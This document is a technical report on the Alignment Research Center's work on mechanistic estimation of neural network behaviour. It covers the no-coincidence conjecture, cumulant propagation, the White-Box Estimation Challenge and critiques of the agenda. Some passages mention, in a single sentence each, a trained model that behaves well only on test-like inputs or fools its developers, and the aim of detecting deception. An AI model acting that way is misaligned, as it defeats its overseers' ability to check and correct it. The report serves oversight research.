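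The same account gives an example where following the rule helps. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score up to 2^30. A sampler checks m numbers and divides their total score by m. A mechanistic estimator divides the same total by 2^30, on the presumption that the scores are unrelated and average zero. If the scores behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. The mechanistic estimate is then about that accurate, whereas 10,000 samples have a standard error of 0.01. Both methods can use randomly chosen numbers, and they differ only in how they treat the numbers left unchecked. The presumption that the scores are unrelated is unproven, though according to the account, it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

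Whether to apply a measured correction depends on how the estimate will be used. Someone who wants to know how often a network fails on inputs from a known distribution should apply it, because random samples are representative whatever causes the failures. The Center wants to train a model against the estimate, and the model might behave well only on inputs that resemble tests. A correction measured on those inputs could be accurate for them and badly wrong in deployment. It would also hide an unexplained gap between the estimate and the samples, which is a useful warning that the estimator has missed some structure. Someone still has to find that structure, even if the correction isn't applied. A tester can serve both purposes by recording the heuristic estimate and the measured correction separately.

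The Center does allow samples for learning about the inputs. It reasons that training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has optimised the outside world that way. Suppose the input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and we want to estimate how often the input exceeds 2. Estimating the mean from samples and then calculating the probability takes about 7.6 times fewer samples than counting the inputs above 2. This gain depends on the input actually being normally distributed.

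### How a repair can make things worse

A tester who measures many covariances and corrects for all of them will also correct for noise. Suppose twenty clauses are independent, so that the estimate of 0.069 is right. With 100 samples, the 190 measured covariances won't be exactly zero, and adding all the corrections typically moves the estimate by about 0.014, or 20 per cent. The repaired estimate will also tend to agree with those 100 samples better than it should. Trying many repairs and keeping the one that fits best has the same effect. As with the original test, the tester needs fresh samples to check the repaired estimate, and new ones after every further repair.

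Searching only for arguments that would close the gap can also make the estimate worse. Take the sum of 100 unknown signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best initial estimate is 0, and the true sum is typically within about 10 of that. Someone who looks only for proofs that a sign is +1 will find about 50 of them and raise the estimate to 50, which is probably far from the true sum even though every proof is valid. Checking ten signs at random and including whatever is found reduces the expected squared error from 100 to 90.

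Fresh samples don't fully protect against a one-sided search. If samples suggest that the sum is 10, the searcher can stop after proving that ten terms are +1, which makes the estimate match exactly. New samples will confirm the total because the searcher stopped when the estimate matched the earlier ones, but they don't show that those ten terms explain it. It is safer to decide what to examine before looking at the sign of the gap, and to include every correlation found, in either direction. The tester can then check the explanation by using it to predict something else, such as the average of an intermediate quantity or the output under a different input distribution.

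Even an unbiased search can make an estimate worse. In Christiano and colleagues' example of three unknown signs, a proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1. If the other two are equally likely to be +1 or −1, the true sum is 3 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and −1 in a quarter. The new estimate is closer when the sum is 3 or 1, but when it is −1 the error grows from 1 to 2. The average squared error still falls from 3 to 2, so the proof is worth using.

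Discarding every repair that widens the gap would therefore throw out some valid ones. A valid repair can still leave the estimate wrong, so the repaired estimate needs its own test. If it fails, there is probably more structure to find.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Center's approach assumes that when a gap is too large for chance, there is always an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the informal version of this idea the no-coincidence principle. If something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

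The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and an advice string π, such that:

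- for every C for which P(C) is true, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V accepts

If a random circuit behaves like a random permutation, it almost never satisfies P. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is around 10^-445. Some circuits satisfy P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit satisfying P has a feature that most random circuits lack and that can be pointed out with a short string.

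V doesn't have to be a proof checker. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The same calculation now gives P a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept some advice for every circuit of this kind that satisfies P. Since nobody can easily tell which ones do, V will probably accept some that don't. The 99 per cent allows for such mistakes. If it were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. It would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

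The Center first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. It dropped this version partly because V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. Sampling can't settle the final property, because an input that breaks it may be too rare to find.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those that satisfied P had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to refute but isn't evidence for it.

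Some surprising facts are true by luck and need no explanation. Hilton proposes comparing how unlikely a fact is with how many bits it takes to describe. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance, about ten will be true by luck. Similarly, when a tester checks thousands of outputs and reports the largest gap, that gap may be due to luck.

### Wide networks as a baseline

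*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) looks for a version of the conjecture that applies to neural networks. This first requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise an apparent coincidence might be ordinary.

Dunbar and Aaronson find that in very wide, deep networks with suitably scaled random weights, different inputs give nearly independent outputs if and only if the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because it averages 0.399. For two inputs with zero correlation, their formula shows ReLU raising the correlation between the network's values to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over successive layers, and eventually towards 1. If 0.399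 is subtracted from ReLU's output, the correlation shrinks instead, falling from 0.5 to 0.43, then to 0.36, and continuing towards zero.

Similar outputs for many inputs therefore need no special explanation in a random ReLU network, though they would in a tanh network. The result relies on a large-width approximation and guarantees only that the remaining dependence is polynomially small in the width. For random reversible circuits, the dependence is exponentially small.

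Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. A random network replaces the reversible circuit, and P is now the property that none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output negative in every coordinate. The two requirements for V stay the same. They say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

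As worded, it seems to fail for an uninteresting reason. Each input has a 2^-n chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input. V would have to accept some advice for each of those networks, so it couldn't reject all advice for 99 per cent of random networks. A rarer property would avoid this. For example, if only half of the output coordinates had to be negative, the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2), and a network with none would be a real coincidence.

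### Whether anyone can find the explanation

Even if the original conjecture is true, it guarantees only that short advice exists, not that anyone can find it. It also concerns an all-or-nothing property of a circuit, so applying it to an average of 0.49 where the estimate was 0.5 means extending it beyond what it states. The Alignment Research Center's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the natural candidate for the Center's main technical risk, because the Center had no simple argument that this should be feasible.

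Studying a network's weights would not reveal the missing correlation if the weights were scrambled thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn more from reading it than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms. The Center acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

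David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he questions the no-coincidence principle even for pure mathematics. His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple heuristic reason for it. The Center was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. One missing explanation isn't a counterexample, but it shows how hard the principle is to test, because a supporter can always say that the explanation hasn't been found yet.

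Matolcsi's biggest concern is about facts that a network has simply learned from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain no deeper reason. Anyone explaining a network has to take some facts like this as given. But if they also take "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, the explanation is useless for detecting deception, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts to allow.

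Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would focus on the right parts of the model. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deceptive part of the model. He puts the chance of the full plan working at about zero, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

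In the discussion below the post, a researcher from the Center conceded that any realistic application would have to deal with facts learned from data. In 2026, another researcher at the Center replied that its position had changed. The Center now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take facts as given only when they describe inputs from an unknown distribution. For example, if a chess program faces a known opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games.

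The new plan also gives the estimator a computing budget, which it uses to calculate unimportant details as needed. The explanation covers the learned structure and can be about as large as the network. The researcher says this arrangement removes the need to decide in advance which facts to explain, though some choice remains about which facts to learn from the data.

Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the reply, but it does make the plan easier to test. On a task such as finding the second-largest number in a list, the input distribution is fully specified and the network has no outside facts to learn. If an estimator for a network trained on that task still disagrees with sampling by more than chance would explain, the Center can't attribute the disagreement to the data.

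## Whether heuristic estimates can match sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set a measurable goal for its estimators of being at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. The center says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough.

### The principle

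Suppose we want the average output of a network with parameters θ on random inputs. The estimator receives θ, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which is a string that describes the network's structure. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation no longer than θ itself (up to a constant factor), such that for every ε:

- the estimator takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor
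- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single output, which is the average squared error of 1/ε² samples
- it is mechanistic

With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs. If a single output has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the true value.

Plain sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so only the third, that the algorithm be mechanistic, gives the principle any content. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's rough test is whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, though it says this isn't entirely correct. The Center considers its sense of the word firm enough to guide research, but two people could still disagree about whether a given algorithm counts. Nobody has proved the principle, and the Center's *AlgZoo*, a post about very small trained models, calls it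 a conjecture.

As stated so far, it also has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, the Center gives the network a second input, the context c, and asks for the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. In a chess program, for example, c could be a position and x the random choices made while playing on from it. The explanation can't depend on c, so if c has 100 bits, the explanation would need to list averages for 2^100 contexts, which is far too many.

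The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. Requiring accuracy in every context would be too demanding, because c could be an arbitrary computer program that the network runs, and the estimator would have to predict its behaviour without any explanation of it. But averaging allows rare, large errors. If the output is 0 or 1 with a variance of about 1/4, and ε is 0.01, an estimator could be off by nearly 1 in one context out of 40,000 and still satisfy the condition. This could be a serious problem if the rare context is the dangerous one.

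### Building the explanation during training

The principle is that an explanation exists, but an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. The Center therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm uses a random seed to set the starting weights and the order of the data, and outputs a set of parameters. An explaining algorithm gets the same seed and produces π, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. The estimator's error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

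The explaining algorithm can follow the training run and record structure as it forms. If this takes as long as the training itself, it doubles the total computation, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The original version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. If training has picked an unlucky setting out of many random ones, the explaining algorithm can include this in the explanation because it follows the search, but it can't give a short proof. The Center accepts such unproven claims because an explanation produced by following the training run is accurate on average anyway. If the estimator had to verify them, the Center would let it run longer by a factor equal to the number of parameters, which is a billion times longer for a network with a billion parameters.

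### What losing to sampling implies

If the principle is true, an estimator that is less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation is missing structure. This gives a tester a standard for judging a whole estimator instead of a single estimate. Suppose that, over many contexts or networks, an estimator is as accurate as 2,000 samples but takes as much computation as 10,000. Sampling reaches the same accuracy with a fifth of the computation, so the networks should contain structure that the estimator doesn't account for.

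The inference has two weak points. The principle ignores constant factors, so an estimator could also lose to sampling by a factor of five because its algorithm is inefficient. The estimator may also include all the relevant structure but handle it badly, as one version by Wu and colleagues did with repeated neurons.

Matching sampling doesn't mean that the estimator has found everything, either. Take the earlier 100-bit circuit whose output is effectively random on 1,024 patterns. If an estimator checks n of the patterns and counts the rest as 50/50, its squared error is smaller than that of n samples by a factor of

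1024² / (n(1024 − n)).

The factor is about 100 with 10 checks, and its minimum is 4, at 512 checks. An estimator that only equalled sampling on such circuits could therefore still be improved. The Center expects that many computations have a range of budgets, like the one around 512 here, where the best possible mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. The Center hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would easily beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

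### Cumulant propagation

The most developed result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and standard normal inputs. An MLP is a network in which every neuron in a layer is connected to every neuron in the next. In terms of the principle, the weights are the context, and there is no explanation because random weights contain no structure to point out.

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to cumulants of higher order. They choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows:

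1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, combine the cumulants by an exact rule. For example, the third cumulant of outputs a, b and c is the sum of W_ai W_bj W_ck κ(X_i, X_j, X_k) over all i, j and k.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a sum of Hermite polynomials, fitted to the neuron's estimated mean and variance. Use this to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones, and leave out terms that are too small to matter.
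4. Repeat for every layer and report the estimated means of the outputs.

With K = 1 the algorithm tracks little more than means, and with K = 2 it is a form of covariance propagation. For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the squared error, relative to the variance of one output, falls as 1/n^K. Ignoring constant factors, at a width of 256 this equals the error from averaging 256 samples for K = 1, about 65,000 for K = 2, 17 million for K = 3 and 4.3 billion for K = 4. A tester with more compute can therefore use a higher order, and needs to in order to match the accuracy of sampling. But each increase of one in K multiplies the computation by about n, because there are n^K cumulants of order K.

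Leaving out small terms works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly dependent. A neuron's dependence on itself doesn't shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle cumulants that contain the same neuron more than once separately, calculating them from Hermite expansions of the powers of the ReLU's output. For odd K, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. When K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances.

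### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. A faster version takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is no larger than about 1/n². It saves a factor of n by storing each table of K-th-order cumulants as a combination of smaller tables, without changing the answer.

The algorithm saves a factor of the width, so it is certain to beat sampling on wide enough networks of any fixed depth. The theorem doesn't give the width required. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended. Its guarantee is for the average over random weights, not for any particular network.

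Depth is the main limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the network's width. If so, a deeper network needs to be proportionally wider for the same accuracy.

### Experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. They compared squared error at equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications the computer carries out. At a width of 256, the faster version beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when K was 4. At small widths, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

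In the shallow networks, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling still did not match the heuristic estimates. This method spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, and it improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10.

These comparisons count operations rather than running time. Wu and colleagues left redundant calculations out of their counts, reasoning that an optimised program could skip them, but their own program still performs them. In running time, the algorithm often does worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise the algorithm for the hardware. That is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated the speedup.

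The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. With K = 3, the estimate took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities down to about 1.8 × 10^-6, where 5,695 samples would give a relative error of about 1,000 per cent. The algorithm continued to beat every alternative they tried, including always guessing zero, until the probability was close to 2 × 10^-8.

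This result is much better than the one from activation modelling on language models in 2024, where importance sampling performed better. But the two tasks are very different. Here, the rare event is an ordinary neuron in a random network taking a large value, and the distribution of that value is close to a Gaussian, with small corrections that the algorithm calculates. A trained model might produce a rare output through a specific combination of features, which a few low-order corrections would probably not reveal.

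### Products of random functions

The Center has also studied averages of long products. Each factor is the same simple function F with its own random parameters:

M(c, x) = F(c_1, x) × F(c_2, x) × … × F(c_k, x).

If F is 1 when x lies on a chosen side of a random plane through the origin (a half-space) and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability that x lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active. Random 3-CNF formulas fit the same pattern, with one clause per factor.

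The Alignment Research Center multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. An example with two factors shows how this retains a correlation. Let x be standard normal, and let unit vectors v1 and v2 define the planes. Each factor is 1 when x has a non-negative dot product with its vector, and 0 otherwise. The best linear approximation to the first factor is 1/2 + (v1·x)/√(2π). Multiplying this by the second factor and averaging gives 1/4 + (v1·v2)/(2π). For two random vectors in 100 dimensions, v1·v2 is typically around 0.1 in size. If it is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true probability is 0.26594, while assuming independence gives 0.25.

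With more planes and a larger budget, the estimator keeps polynomials of a higher degree d. In n dimensions, d is the largest degree for which n^d is at most 1/ε². What the estimator keeps depends on the factors still to come. The distribution of those factors is known, so the estimator can calculate which features of the current product are likely to affect the final average and discard the rest.

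The Center says that it roughly matches or beats sampling in this way, up to logarithmic factors, for random half-spaces and random 3-CNF formulas. It is further behind on permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. A permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row and column. For matrices of +1s and −1s, matching sampling was trivial because the products are uncorrelated. The details are in internal notes that the Center has shared, not in a finished paper, so these results are less certain than the theorem about random networks.

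### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a competition to write programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate each neuron's average output. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the Center's own methods break down as networks get deeper, and that the Center is very confident others can improve them. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

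AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest, gives each program a budget of FLOPs per network. The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, or by 0.5 if that fraction is below 0.5. The lowest average score wins. A program that samples half as much gets the same score, because its squared error doubles while the multiplier halves. If a program exceeds the budget, AIcrowd replaces its estimates for that network with zeros. The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen, which protects against programs tuned to the public ones.

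The warm-up used networks 256 wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and set a budget of 2.72 × 10^11 FLOPs, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of a network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Prizes total more than $150,000, part of which is for the best algorithmic idea. For that prize, the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

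Among the methods that entrants published in Phase 1, those that ran the network on many inputs clearly scored better than the others. The competitor jamesrahenry (2026) collected the entrants' own reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, with the help of a language model. Plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10^-7 on the public networks. One team scored 9.1 × 10^-8, about seven times better, with 66,048 input directions chosen to be evenly spread. (Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the direction needs to vary.) The same team's cumulant-based estimator scored 1.65 × 10^-6, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

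That estimator still greatly improved on the Center's own algorithm. In the team's tests, its squared error was 77 per cent lower than with third-order cumulant propagation and 48 per cent lower than with fourth-order, using about 1/200th of the fourth-order computation. The team also improved its winning method by using a cumulant calculation to predict the averages at layer 9. It used the difference between the predicted and sampled averages to correct the final estimate, like the control variates in the previous section. This reduced the squared error by about 18 per cent.

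An earlier post, also titled *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory. Another competitor found that 95 per cent of the error after a layer was inherited from the layer before, according to jamesrahenry. Small approximation errors can therefore accumulate across the many layers of a deep network.

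By the Center's own standard, the known cumulant methods are missing something in these networks. It is probably the combined effect of many small dependences that the algorithms leave out, since the weights are random and so contain no learned structure.

Greater width helps heuristic estimates, as the (L/n)^K conjecture implies. In a comparison by jamesrahenry, the depth at which plain sampling overtook a basic analytic estimator rose from below 24 at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At width 256 and depth 32, the two were about equal. But sampling used only two runs per unit of width, or 512 at width 256. The contest allows over 100 times as many, which improves the sampled average but not the basic estimator.

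No one has independently checked these results, and the published methods may not be the best ones. Two scores far below the rest disappeared from the public ranking after a final rescoring. The entry that ranked first after the rescoring, with a score of 1.8 × 10^-8, had no published method, so it could be mechanistic. The results on unseen networks had not come out by 18 August.

The method of evenly spread directions also shows why the missing definition matters. It doesn't depend on random draws, so it could pass the Center's rough test for a mechanistic algorithm. But it runs the network on some inputs and assumes the others behave similarly, which the Center's stricter rule forbids.

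AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announces a change in width to 1,024 and in depth to 16, which should suit cumulant methods better. The budget of 2^41 FLOPs again allows about 65,000 runs. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

### Why random networks are the easy case

The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimating random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, and the Center expects this to be much harder.

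Cumulant propagation relies on the low-order cumulants mattering most, and training can change that. A network's output is a weighted sum of the n neurons in its last hidden layer, so the output's k-th cumulant is a sum of n^k terms, each a cumulant of k neurons multiplied by their k weights. If the weights have random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about n^(k/2) times the size of one term. If training made all the terms the same sign, the sum could be n^k times the size of one term. With 1,000 neurons, that is up to 1,000 times larger than with random signs for k = 2, and up to a million times larger for k = 4, though one set of weights can rarely align every term. A fourth-order cumulant that was negligible before training could therefore become the largest, and an algorithm that stops at K = 3 would leave it out.

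The Center suspects that an explanation, updated slightly as training proceeds, could fix this by showing which high-order cumulants to track. The algorithm would then need to calculate only those, instead of all n^4 cumulants of order four.

### A trained second layer

In its first serious attempt at a trained case, the Alignment Research Center studies a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained. The Center treats the network's final sum f, before the last activation function, as one polynomial in the inputs. It does not propagate cumulants through the neurons, because the output weights could make cumulants of any order important.

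In the Hermite form, the coefficients of degree 1 are a list of numbers a, those of degree 2 are a matrix B, and those of degree d are a table with d dimensions. If f has only the first two, then

f(x) = a·x + xᵀBx − tr(B),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For standard normal inputs the mean of f is 0, its variance is |a|² + 2tr(B²), and its third cumulant is 6aᵀBa + 8tr(B³). Each term comes from a different way of multiplying copies of a and B together. The cumulants of f then give the average output after the last activation function.

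Two problems remain. The first is how to obtain the coefficients, and the Center's solution is to put them in the explanation. The explanation has enough room for the ones that matter as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and the Center believes an explaining algorithm could learn them alongside training.

The second problem is adding up the terms, of which there are infinitely many when all degrees are present. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a layer that is merely large, the Center is looking for ways to identify and skip terms that must be negligible. In 2025 it described its progress as substantial but partial. Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, since practical training changes every layer.

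### Evidence from networks that have been trained

There is some evidence that estimates of this kind can guide training. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the smaller network's weights stop being random. They also cite earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

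However, an estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be a useful training signal, as Wu's experiment on small recurrent networks showed. No published result shows a mechanistic estimator matching sampling on a fully trained network, and the Alignment Research Center's list of posts in late September 2026 included no newer work on the problem.

### Half-spaces, recurrent networks and compression

Even a single layer is unsolved if its weights are trained. The Center can estimate the probability for random half-spaces, but not for half-spaces whose vectors were trained to minimise some loss. It doesn't know whether such a simple case needs an explanation. Random vectors are also a problem if they aren't spread evenly in all directions. The Center believes it has solved the case where one direction differs from the rest, but it has no general solution.

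Random recurrent networks are unsolved too. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, whereas each layer of an MLP has new random weights. A dependence that arises at one step can therefore recur at the next and build up. Recurrent networks can also, in principle, carry out any computation, so the Center thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in them than in MLPs.

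The Center considers this case important because it may offer a route to handling trained networks. Suppose that any structure that would mislead an estimator also allows a shorter description of the network. The explanation could then be a description of the network, compressed until no structure remains to be removed. For the estimator's purposes, that description would be like a random program for a more general kind of machine. An estimator that worked for random programs would then also work for trained networks.

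The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully specify the trained network. But recovering the network from this description means repeating the training run, which is too slow for an estimator. The explanation might therefore need to include a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

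The Alignment Research Center no longer thinks the compression idea works exactly as first stated. A network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, to its own weights and then use only the result. The structure that matters could be in that result, and compressing the weights would not reveal it.
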